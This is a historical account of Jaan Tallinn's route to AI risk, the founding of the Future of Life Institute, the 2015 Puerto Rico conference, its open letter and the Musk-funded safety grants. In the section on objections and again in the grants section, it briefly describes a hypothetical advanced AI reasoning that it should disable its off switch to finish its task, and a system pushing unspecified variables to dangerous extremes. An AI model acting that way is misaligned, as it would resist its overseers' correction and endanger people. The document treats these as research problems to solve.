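# Jaan Tallinn's recollections of co-founding the Future of Life Institute

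## How Tallinn came to AI risk and helped found the institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, above all artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in the Boston area in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, the graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype. Much of its public profile comes from an open letter of March 2023, whose signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

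Tallinn has spoken about the founding several times since, but only briefly. The two most helpful interviews are with Labenz, in the April 2023 podcast episode *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, and with Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, in late April 2026. In both, Tallinn says more about how he came to AI risk than about the institute, so most of the detail on the founding comes from Tegmark, Aguirre and Krakovna.

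### From Skype to Yudkowsky's essays

Tallinn, born in Soviet Estonia in 1972, ran a computer games company for ten years before moving into peer-to-peer software, which lets users' machines exchange data directly instead of through a central server. His first worldwide success was Kazaa, a file-sharing program. He told Hsu that one of his co-founders once claimed it carried 60% of the world's internet traffic. Tallinn never learned where the number came from but found it plausible. Lawsuits on three continents followed. Skype, the internet calling program, came next, and eBay bought it in 2005 for $2.5 billion, by Labenz's figure.

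In 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype and looking for something to do next, Tallinn came across the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who argued that machines more intelligent than people could end human history unless someone first worked out how to make them safe. The essays, about a thousand by Tallinn's count, appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. They were in no useful order and had long comment threads, so Tallinn wrote software to make them readable. It collected Yudkowsky's posts, sorted them by date, annotated the links to show which were worth opening, and cut off each comment thread after Yudkowsky's last reply. Tallinn eventually concluded that "this man can write faster than I can read" and sent him a cold email.

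They met in 2009, probably in the spring, since Tallinn told Labenz in April 2023 that they had met almost exactly fourteen years earlier. He had gone to test the arguments and found no flaws in them. He says he then asked himself how he could help.

Labenz asked Tallinn for the strongest version of the argument as it stood in 2009. Tallinn replied that humans, rather than chimpanzees, determine the planet's future because humans are more capable, and that AI developers are now working hard to remove that advantage. He said AI will probably not stop at the human level. His argument does not require AI to be conscious. He thinks competence and consciousness probably have little to do with each other, and that a very competent system with no inner life could still take control of the future from humans. He gave this version of the argument weeks after the release of GPT-4, and it may not match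 what he and Yudkowsky said to each other in 2009.

The general outline is better supported. In 2011 Tallinn discussed Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the notes from GiveWell (2011), Tallinn credits SIAI as the first group to bring the problem of "Friendly AI" to his attention, and says that pointing out the problem was by far its most important contribution. He also admits that he knows little of its research output. So by 2011, two years after the meeting, Tallinn was already telling the story he told in 2023 and 2026. The later versions leave out that SIAI won him over by stating the problem, and that he made no large claims for its research.

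Tallinn also had a practical reason for choosing AI risk. In remarks the Future of Life Institute (2015) published that April, he granted that inequality and global warming were very important but said he "couldn't make a significant difference in these areas". AI risk had few backers at the time, and one wealthy engineer could plausibly change its prospects.

### Lending a name and buying a voice

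Tallinn told Labenz that, besides sending Yudkowsky's group some money, he did two things once he was convinced. One was to present the arguments to people who would want "some brand behind the person who is making the arguments". As a founder of Skype, he could get a hearing from people who might not have listened to the author of a thousand blog posts.

Tallinn adapted his pitch about AI risk to the listener. He sometimes asked people whether they could program and whether they had children, and the answers gave him four different ways to explain the situation. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a profile from about nine years after his meeting with Yudkowsky, describes him as constantly travelling the world to give talks on superintelligence while funding research into "friendly" AI, meaning machines that will not wipe people out in pursuit of their goals. In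 the 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, he supported Yudkowsky by quoting Moshe Looks, whom he introduced as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human mental abilities). According to Tallinn, Looks had told other AI developers that they really should listen to Yudkowsky.

This effort first led to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, which Tallinn founded in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Tallinn says he convinced Price that these topics were important. He co-founded FLI in 2014.

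His other strategy was to invest. Tallinn already held stakes in some start-ups, and he thought his reputation might get him "a foot in the door" at companies developing potentially dangerous technology. He saw at once that his money would speed up the work that worried him, so he compromised by keeping his holdings small, never a majority, "just enough to have a voice". To meet Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the London AI company DeepMind, he had to walk up to him at a conference. He told Hsu that he had known Hassabis since about 2011. The two became friends, and Tallinn became an investor in DeepMind and later a board member. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a biographical note for a Singapore conference on AI, lists him as a former investor director of the company. His involvement with DeepMind made the next introductions easier, and he later backed other laboratories, including Anthropic.

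Tallinn told Labenz that he offered founders his independence as an investor. He invested his own money and had no boss, whereas venture capitalists answer to their funds' investors. If the founders felt uneasy about a defence contract, for example, he would take their side and could afford to give up the profit.

It is hard to establish how much influence this voice gave Tallinn, and he has become modest about it. In 2026 he told Hsu that he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do. One reason can be seen at DeepMind, which Google bought in January 2014. Tallinn kept up his friendship with Hassabis, but he suspects that much of Hassabis's effort now goes into navigating Google's internal politics. He recalled that Hassabis had once planned to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use that lead to work on safety. By Tallinn's account, the plan failed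 once OpenAI and then other rivals joined the race.

### Five founders

Tallinn described the founding of FLI to Labenz in a single sentence, saying he thought Tegmark "already was very primed to these arguments" and that this was how the institute got started. He says he persuaded Price, whereas Tegmark was already more or less persuaded. Three years later he told Hsu that his early strategy had been almost entirely to support the few niche groups that existed and to create more mainstream awareness, "especially in academia". He said that was why he started CSER, and then FLI a couple of years later.

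Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, gives a much longer account, in which the idea did not begin with Tallinn. Since learning about the nuclear arms race at fourteen, Tegmark had worried that technology was growing faster than the wisdom to manage it. His New Year's resolution for 2014 was to stop complaining about anything unless he had seriously considered what he could do about it himself. During his book tour that January, he and his wife, Chita-Tegmark, planned a non-profit. She insisted on a positive name. Oxford already had a Future of Humanity Institute, so they chose the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark also liked for being more inclusive.

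The couple persuaded Aguirre to join next, over dinner in Santa Cruz on 22 January. He and Tegmark had run another non-profit together for years, the Foundational Questions Institute. The tour continued to London, where Hassabis showed Tegmark round DeepMind. Hassabis had visited him at MIT two years before, and the company's growth since then gave Tegmark what he calls a visceral feeling that it might succeed.

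The following evening, Tegmark called Tallinn over Skype and explained the plan. Within an hour, Tallinn had agreed to fund the institute at up to $100,000 a year. Tegmark recalls Tallinn joking a year later, after FLI's conference in Puerto Rico, that this was the best investment he had ever made.

Krakovna was the last to join. Tegmark wanted someone to lead a team of young volunteers, and she was a Harvard graduate student who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and founded a shared house for about a dozen idealists. The couple invited her to their home a few days after the London call, and Tegmark writes that they had founded FLI before they finished the sushi.

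Tallinn's "I started" does not quite match Tegmark's chronology. Tegmark's account is more specific, with dates and places, and he wrote it three years after the events, while Tallinn was speaking off the cuff after twelve. Tegmark is also the hero of his own account, but Krakovna, writing in 2014, likewise described the institute as a project that Tegmark spearheaded and the other four co-founded, and thanked Tallinn and another donor, Matt Wage, for seed funding. On this evidence, Tallinn was FLI's first known backer and a full founder, but the initiative came from Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark. That is consistent with what Tallinn said in 2023. The evidence does not show how far earlier conversations with Tallinn, whom Tegmark already called a friend, had helped prepare Tegmark for the idea.

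Aguirre is vaguer about who did what. He told Filan (2025), who hosts the AI safety podcast *AXRP*, that he, Tegmark and "a few others" had begun to think about transformative technologies and how to steer them. At the time, AI was only just starting to work, AGI seemed decades or even centuries away, and the subject was "pleasantly abstract". He started the forecasting site Metaculus at the same time, partly to serve the institute, though he has since found its forecasts surprisingly little use to FLI. He supports Tallinn's account on one point, recalling that FLI began as "a more academic group" that brought researchers, companies and non-profits together before they were talking to one another.

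In FLI's first months, Krakovna described it as an all-volunteer group that relied on brainstorming meetings, with local scientists and students proposing projects and the members choosing among them. Tegmark held these meetings at his house and assembled an advisory board that included Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He recalls that the first project from the meetings was a newspaper article on AI, which he wrote with Hawking, Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek. All five founders still sit on the board, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as chief executive, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Our people*.

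### The launch at MIT

Sources disagree about when the institute was founded. Tegmark had his sushi dinner with Krakovna around the beginning of February 2014. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* gives March, while the Future of Life Institute's *Our history* gives May. A photograph in Tegmark's book shows the five founders celebrating the incorporation at another sushi dinner on 23 May. The photograph dates only the celebration, so the legal founding could have been in March, but the wiki's entry does not tie that month to any particular event.

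Tallinn's short accounts of the founding don't mention the public launch, but *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) places it at 7 p.m. on Saturday 24 May 2014, in auditorium 10-250 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The event was a panel discussion called "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", chaired by the actor and science communicator Alan Alda. George Church spoke on synthetic biology, Ting Wu on personal genetics, Andrew McAfee on the economics of automation, Wilczek on near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn on long-term AI and "singularity scenarios", in which machine intelligence rapidly advances far beyond the human level.

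A week later, CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) welcomed FLI and named Tallinn as one of the institute's five founding members. It quoted FLI's mission as supporting research and initiatives for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". The quoted mission mentions neither AI nor nuclear weapons.

### Why a second organisation

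By then Tallinn had already co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, which was less than two years old. His closest explanation of why a second institute was needed is a comparison he made in 2023 on the London Futurists podcast. Wood and Chace list the differences between CSER and FLI as the episode's first topic in *The AI suicide race, with Jaan Tallinn*, and Chace reports Tallinn's answer in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*. Tallinn called CSER a "broad-spectrum antibiotic" because it studies a wide range of dangers, including climate change. He said it is also more academic and research-focused, and therefore slower, while FLI concentrates on the two risks it considers most urgent, nuclear weapons and AI.

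This fairly describes the two organisations in 2023, but it is less certain as a motive for founding FLI in 2014, because FLI was also broad at first. Two of the five speakers at its launch were geneticists, and Aguirre told Filan that the institute had become more focused on AI, rather than other transformative technologies, only in recent years.

The difference in pace is easier to trace to the beginning. Tegmark had his first recruit in January 2014, FLI launched publicly in May, and by the following January it was hosting leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico. University research centres can seldom move that quickly, but FLI was a volunteer group that met in a private house. Krakovna made a similar distinction in 2014, when someone asked how FLI differed from its older sister organisations. She said it focused less on research than CSER or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and more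 on outreach, and that its location gave it direct access to researchers at Harvard and MIT. That also makes sense of Tallinn's remark about academia. CSER was part of a university and produced scholarship, while FLI set out to change what scholars elsewhere, particularly AI researchers, were willing to discuss.

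## The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

Seven months after the launch at MIT, FLI brought about eighty people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It ran from the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 until lunch on Monday 5 January. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted leading AI developers to meet one another and experts in economics, law and ethics, and to identify research that would help people benefit from AI while avoiding its pitfalls. They admitted no journalists, and nobody could share another person's talk or remarks without permission. A LessWrong member noted in *Slides online from The Future of AI* that the organisers also kept the meeting private until it was over.

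Tallinn paid for at least part of the conference. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER, took part and names him as the funder in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a report for FLI's website. FLI's own page acknowledges money and organisational help from Tallinn, FLI and CSER together. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, an earlier version of the same report on a Cambridge University site, names FLI and CSER as joint organisers, while the version on FLI's site mentions only FLI.

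### The participants and the programme

FLI's group photograph names 79 people. The participant list, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), has 77 short biographies. Seventy-two people appear in both, which makes 84 names in all. Five people have a biography but are missing from the photograph, and they may not have attended.

Google employees were the largest group, with at least eleven people counting those from DeepMind. They included DeepMind's founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, along with the neural network researcher Ilya Sutskever and Google's general counsel, Kent Walker. Elon Musk and two people from Vicarious, an AI start-up in which Tallinn had invested, also came. The academics included Russell, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.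 Also present were Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, and Francesca Rossi, president of the field's largest international conference body.

The existing safety groups were well represented. Yudkowsky came with several colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Nick Bostrom led a group from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh attended for CSER.

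A typical session lasted three hours, with a few twenty-minute talks followed by a panel. After lunch the organisers left more than two hours for "free play" and small-group discussions on the beach. Saturday began with four overview talks, by Ryan Calo on law, Erik Brynjolfsson on economics, Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future. The rest of Saturday was about jobs and economic growth, and Monday morning was about law and ethics, including who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone.

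The organisers scheduled the most contentious questions for Sunday and split them between the morning and the afternoon. In the morning, Hassabis, Mitchell and Dileep George of Vicarious spoke on whether human-level AI would come, when, and by what route, such as ordinary engineering or emulating a whole human brain. The organisers asked participants to save anything about machines' goals or ethics for the afternoon. In that session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", Bostrom, Bart Selman of Cornell, Tallinn and Musk spoke on the possibility that an AI able to improve its own design would rapidly surpass humans.

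The confidentiality rule left little public evidence of who disagreed with whom. FLI later posted slides or texts from thirteen of the seventeen speakers, but none from Hassabis or Musk. Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, while some experts thought it was centuries away. These guesses are weak evidence of what the whole field believed, because they came from people who had accepted an invitation to spend a weekend on the future of AI.

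### Tallinn's talk

Tallinn's fullest statement on the conference is the talk he gave there. Its text gives a better date for his first meeting with Yudkowsky than his later interviews do. They met in March 2009, in a café beside a Californian highway, and talked for four hours.

Tallinn told the audience that he invested in AI start-ups so that he could "hang around in their kitchen" and talk about safety. He thought CSER had "pretty much" solved his other problem, the arguments' lack of reputable backers, and joked that its main contribution was a standard answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" With Cambridge's name and a distinguished advisory board behind the subject, people could no longer dismiss it just because of who was raising it.

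Tallinn wanted the Puerto Rico conference to create a working relationship between safety advocates and AI researchers. He asked safety groups to write code and build formal models, so that nobody could mistake their work for "post-modernist babbling", and praised MIRI for having started. He asked AI researchers to give up their weakest arguments and to encourage a culture of care in their organisations, stricter than that of the Manhattan Project. He was wary of governments and called politics "a very blunt instrument" whose side effects usually outweighed its intended effects. This view is in tension with the 2023 letter, in which FLI asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause.

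Tallinn was hopeful about the conference's effect. He said that if it pulled AI research significantly towards safety, one could make "a hilarious case" that sponsoring it was "the best way humanity has spent money, ever". Tegmark remembered Tallinn making a similar joke, without the condition, that funding FLI was his best investment.

Near the end he recommended research on existential risk because it was "just so much fun". In 2026 he told another interviewer on Hsu's podcast that the first ten years were fascinating, when there were philosophers to talk to and start-ups were making surprising progress, but that now "it's just a job".

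### Objections from AI researchers

Tallinn complained that AI researchers kept repeating about a dozen "knee-jerk statements" against the case for safety. He answered one at length, the "doomsayers" argument that people have always predicted the end of the world to get attention and that AI safety is more of the same. In reply, he cited LA-602, a report that Manhattan Project physicists wrote six months before the first nuclear test on whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and destroy the Earth. He called it the first piece of existential risk research and said that lumping such scientists together with religious prophets makes careful warnings harder to hear.

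The example shows that a frightening question can deserve a sober answer, but not that the danger is real, since the physicists concluded that the test was safe. They had equations to work with, whereas nobody in 2015 could do a comparable calculation for AI, which may be why Tallinn was so keen on formal models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he recalled that the physicists had found a roughly threefold safety margin, but that the next very important calculation, of a thermonuclear bomb's yield, turned out to be wrong.

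Others argued that because nobody knows what advanced AI will be like, there is no reason to worry. Tallinn quoted Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who wanted to take a stick bearing the words "'we don't know' does not mean 'we are safe'" and hit people who made this argument.

Programmers had a different objection, since they are used to stopping and debugging any program that misbehaves. Tallinn admitted in the talk that this habit made superintelligence harder to discuss with them. He replied to the objection in an interview with Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, arguing that a system able to model its makers would work out that it had an off switch. It would then have a reason to disable the switch, because it could not finish its task once switched off. He pointed to early research on "corrigibility", the design of systems that let people correct them.

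The worry also did not depend on machines becoming hostile. Tallinn used Russell's example of a programmer who tells a self-driving car to get from A to B as quickly as possible. The passengers arrive covered in vomit, with police helicopters in pursuit. A speed limit hardly helps, because the car can still accelerate and brake violently. In general, a system will tend to push to an extreme anything its goal leaves out, and some of those extremes are deadly. The usual answer to people who thought human-level AI was centuries off was that safety research might take decades and so should begin at once. Futurism also gives this answer.

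These objections all come from people who were trying to rebut them, and the researchers who held them might have put them better.

### The open letter and the research priorities

FLI announced an open letter on 11 January 2015 (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, FLI website, 2015). In the four-paragraph letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), the signatories note a broad consensus that AI research is progressing steadily, and call for work on how to gain its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They ask for systems that are both capable and "robust and beneficial", without asking anyone to stop or slow down, and say that useful research can begin immediately.

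The attached document, about twelve pages long, lists the research they had in mind. Its short-term topics include AI's effect on jobs and the economy, legal liability for autonomous vehicles and weapons, and four technical problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means ensuring that it doesn't behave in unwanted ways even when it does. Security means protecting the system against attackers, and control means that people can correct it once it is running. The long-term section discusses the same four problems for much more capable machines.

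Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the conference "resulted in" these priorities, and the participants did contribute to the document. The letter itself seems to predate the meeting. In his talk, Tallinn thanks his listeners for signing it and names DeepMind and Vicarious among the signatories. He probably wrote most of the talk before New Year, because he describes Scott Siskind's July 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" as having appeared "earlier this year". Unless he added the thanks at the last minute, FLI had collected many of the participants' signatures before they reached San Juan. Tallinn hoped that the letter would become a "corner stone" of official collaboration between the two communities.

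The early signatories included Hawking, Musk, Tallinn, DeepMind's three founders, Google's research director Peter Norvig and Yann LeCun, head of Facebook's AI laboratory, according to CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*. AAAI's magazine reprinted the letter later that year. An editor's note to the reprint, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives nearly 7,000 signatures by press time, many from AAAI fellows. FLI's page for the letter, dated 28 October 2015, gives a total of 11,251, which may include later signatures.

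### Whether the meeting made AI safety respectable

Tallinn has said surprisingly little about the conference since. The Edge interview, to which Krakovna (2015), in *Jaan Tallinn on existential risks*, linked on 16 April 2015, does not mention it. Tallinn speaks there of a research agenda "coming out pretty soon" that represents a consensus between safety advocates and AI researchers. If he meant the January document, he gave the interview before its release and perhaps before the conference, which could explain the omission. A year later, Danaylov (2016), in *Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on AI and the Singularity*, listed the topics of a 75-minute conversation with him. The list does not include Puerto Rico, though it does include "the conspiracy of physicists to save the world", which may be a joke about FLI.

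His most direct praise is a sentence in *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (Tallinn, 2015), his answer to Edge's annual question for 2015. He writes of "very encouraging progress over the last few years" and gives as an example FLI's success in gathering leading AI researchers to discuss research agendas, standards and ethics, though he does not say that the gathering changed anyone's mind.

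The case that it did rests mainly on who took part. Yudkowsky, who had spent years outside academia and industry, was on a panel with Legg at a conference that the president of the AAAI also attended. The letter also gave researchers a respectable text to sign.

But many of these people needed little persuading. Selman and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, both on the scientific organising committee, had already co-chaired an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, had brought the argument to a wide readership. The LessWrong member who posted about the slides expected 2015 to be "another extraordinary year" for AI risk going mainstream, so at least one observer thought the change was already under way.

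Signing the letter did not commit anyone to much. A researcher could want reliable software and good labour-market studies without believing that AI might kill everyone. LeCun signed the letter, yet Tallinn said on Hsu's podcast in 2026 that LeCun used to be "completely dismissive of any risks".

The progress of AI itself is probably the strongest rival explanation. Futurism attributes the new concern to recent breakthroughs, including milestones that experts had thought were decades away only five years earlier. AI's progress had worried Tallinn too. He told the Puerto Rico audience that Hassabis had played him a video at lunch of DeepMind's Atari program, which had discovered how to win *Breakout* by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn admired the achievement but also thought he was seeing "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin".

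His later remarks suggest a slow change with no single turning point. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), he said that people could now discuss some version of AI safety in public "without being ostracized". He thought there was more to do, because unemployment was still the strangest worry about AI that people could raise in respectable company. By April 2021 he was more satisfied, at least with researchers in the West. He told FLI's podcast that AI researchers had been "very dismissive" of the danger ten years earlier. Older ones still pushed back a little, though they were "much more subdued", while capable young people readily agreed that there was an alignment problem, meaning the difficulty of making AI systems pursue what people want. In that passage he did not credit FLI with the change. The difference he saw between generations also suggests that much of it came from new people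 entering the field, most of whom had not attended the Puerto Rico conference.

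## The research grants funded by Elon Musk

On 15 January 2015, ten days after the Puerto Rico conference ended, Elon Musk announced that he would give FLI $10 million for a worldwide research program on keeping AI beneficial. In the announcement, which appears in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he gives the open letter as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". CSER (2015) expected most of the money to go to technical research, and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

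Tallinn had already contributed by then. In its *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) thanks him for having "single handedly funded" the conference and lists Musk's donation as one of the conference's three big results. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 5% of it on conferences, mainly the one in Puerto Rico, so the meeting cost up to about $145,000, unless FLI paid some of the bills in 2014. Musk gave almost seventy times as much. But he credited the letter, which seems to predate the meeting, so the conference may not have persuaded him.

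### From the call to the awards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened the competition in January with a first wave of about $6 million. According to its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), small teams could apply for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and institutions for up to $1.5 million to set up an AI policy research centre. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education.

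Applicants had to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far surpassed its abilities at the time. It also wanted projects that ordinary funders would turn down, and warned that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research. In *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (Vanian, 2015), Daniel Dewey, who oversaw the grants for FLI, explained why this work needed separate funding. He compared AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure it doesn't blow up. In AI, companies were paying mostly for the first kind of work.

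The review had two stages. Researchers sent a summary of a few hundred words by 1 March, and those FLI invited to continue sent a full proposal by 17 May. Outside experts assessed these proposals in confidence, and a panel met in late June to rank them. FLI then recommended the winners to a donor-advised fund, a charitable account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which made the grants.

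Nearly 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total, and sixteen reviewers took part. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight. FLI's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) put the total awarded at about $7 million, and FLI's annual report put it at $7.1 million. The individual awards in that report add up to $6.7 million, and a later FLI archive page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. FLI does not explain the differences.

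### Open Philanthropy's contribution

Some of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. It had made AI risk a priority in March 2015. Its staff read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising proposals unfunded, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000.

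They gave several reasons. They wanted the first formal call for mainstream academic work on AI safety to go well, and they worried that talented researchers might lose interest in the subject if FLI rejected good proposals. FLI also had to spend Musk's money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year. A one-year project would use part of the first year's money and leave the later years' money idle, so FLI could hardly spend its whole budget if it funded any short projects. Open Philanthropy's money had no such restriction. Its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

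Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but found FLI difficult to work with at times. FLI was both its partner and a charity asking it for money, and staff felt that FLI had not always pointed out problems to them. The first round, for example, had significantly fewer very strong proposals than staff had expected from FLI's figures.

The more serious criticism concerned the size of the grants. FLI told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, which made the long application less worthwhile. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included so little work on deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. If that explanation is right, the preference for small grants helped create a serious gap, because most later advances in AI came from deep learning. Open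 Philanthropy never asked the researchers why they had withdrawn.

### Three of the projects

The awards ranged from $20,000 to $1.5 million. The largest went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Stuart Russell, an FLI adviser, received the largest project grant, $342,727, for work on aligning machines' values with people's. Both had been in Puerto Rico, as had at least three other winners. Some applicants were concerned about who sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the panel's final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured either academics or established safety groups.

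Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, received $250,000 for the most speculative kind of technical work. Her team proposed to use simplified mathematical models to study how to keep very powerful systems aligned with human interests, before anyone could build such a system. They compared this to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's work on rockets in 1903, long before spaceflight. One model was of a "corrigible" agent, which would have no incentive to resist correction. Tallinn had described that incentive to Edge.

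Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to work on a problem closer to existing systems. AI programs of the time could handle uncertainty their designers had anticipated, such as the chance of a known event, but could fail badly when something happened that nobody had thought of. Dietterich proposed algorithms that would detect such "unknown unknowns", act cautiously and request human help. The system would first rule out actions with unsafe outcomes, then choose the most useful of the rest.

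On the policy side, Peter Asaro of The New School received $116,974 to study who is liable when an autonomous machine causes harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Liability is hard to assign because the machine's makers may be unable to predict what it will do, and no one can sue the machine itself, since it is not a legal person. Asaro planned to distinguish the causal, legal and moral senses in which a machine might be an agent, and to write a book with recommendations for regulators.

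### Results after eighteen months

The outcomes of these three projects are difficult to determine. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the program after a year and a half, it mostly avoided naming projects to protect people's reputations. It reported FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. These figures measure activity but don't show whether the work made AI safer.

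Dewey, who had by then moved from FLI to Open Philanthropy, thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the program. He was less impressed by the six policy and strategy projects, at least some of which would probably have gone ahead anyway. The same was true of eight grants to people and groups in the effective altruism movement. Dewey had low confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. He was also assessing a program he had helped to run, and FLI staff reviewed the text before publication.

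Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as safety research to get a grant. But it saw possible effects outside the program. Russell had persuaded the NSF to include language like FLI's in one of its calls for proposals, though the NSF official had contacted him partly because of the open letter and may not have had the grants in mind.

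### The rest of the donation

In July 2015 FLI planned to spend the remaining $4 million on whichever areas proved most promising. Three years later it ran a second competition, for research on artificial general intelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) says that 181 applicants asked for $47 million and ten winners shared $2 million. Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, received $276,000 for research on governing AI, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study what would make competitors in an AI race keep to safety agreements.

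Conn (2018) writes in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* that both rounds came out of the $10 million Musk had originally pledged. Together they used about $8 million of it. FLI's announcements and its annual reports for 2015 and 2018 do not account for the other $2 million or show whether Musk had paid it by then.

### Tallinn on research grants

Tallinn seems to have given no account of the grants program. He does not mention it in his long interviews of April 2021 and April 2026, and there is no record of him choosing topics, reviewers or winners. FLI listed him as a contact on its announcement of the awards and thanked him as a donor in both annual reports.

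The announcement includes one remark by Tallinn, about the research direction in general: "Building advanced AI is like launching a rocket." He said the first challenge is to maximise acceleration, but once the rocket picks up speed, one also has to think about steering. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2021 that Tegmark had since borrowed the comparison.

Tallinn also said in that podcast, though not about the grants, that he was very happy that the alignment community had "grown up a lot in the last five, six years". That period began in 2015 or 2016, when the first grantees were starting work. When FLI held its second competition, it wrote in *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* that the field had expanded since the first round. But AI was advancing quickly in those years and other funders were entering the field, so the growth could have happened without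 Musk's money.

His other remark, about this kind of uncertainty, came as he explained why he had become keen on paying charities to write software. If the market has no reason to produce a program, a donor can be fairly sure it would not otherwise exist, and can then measure how useful it is. With an organisation that "just produces a bunch of research", he said, it is much harder to work out what would have happened without the donation.

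Open Philanthropy had this difficulty with its own share of the money. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off before it contributed, so it appears to have paid for those. But FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants. Six of the eight had gone fairly well after a year, but that doesn't show whether AI safety would be worse off without them. Tallinn later added the complication that safety research can also help make AI more capable.

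By 2021 Tallinn was distributing money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which works differently from FLI's panel. Several recommenders score the applicants independently, then argue about their scores without having to agree. The donors read the arguments and decide which recommenders they trust. Software then allocates the money $1,000 at a time, each time to the applicant that a trusted recommender values most at that point. The recommenders don't know how much money they will control, which Tallinn thought gave them a reason to be honest. The process lets a donor back an unusual judgment that a panel might have voted down, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring what research achieves.

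### Musk, OpenAI and Hassabis's plan

In December 2015, five months after the first awards, Musk co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others. It started as a non-profit laboratory, and Kahn (2020) describes it in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* as a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

Musk also co-founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, in 2016. Tallinn said in 2021 that Musk saw it as a way to widen the communication channel between people and AI. Tallinn thought this was the wrong bottleneck, because AI would still think at least a million times faster than a person. He quoted Robin Hanson's joke that it was like trying to make horses compete with cars by using stronger ropes.

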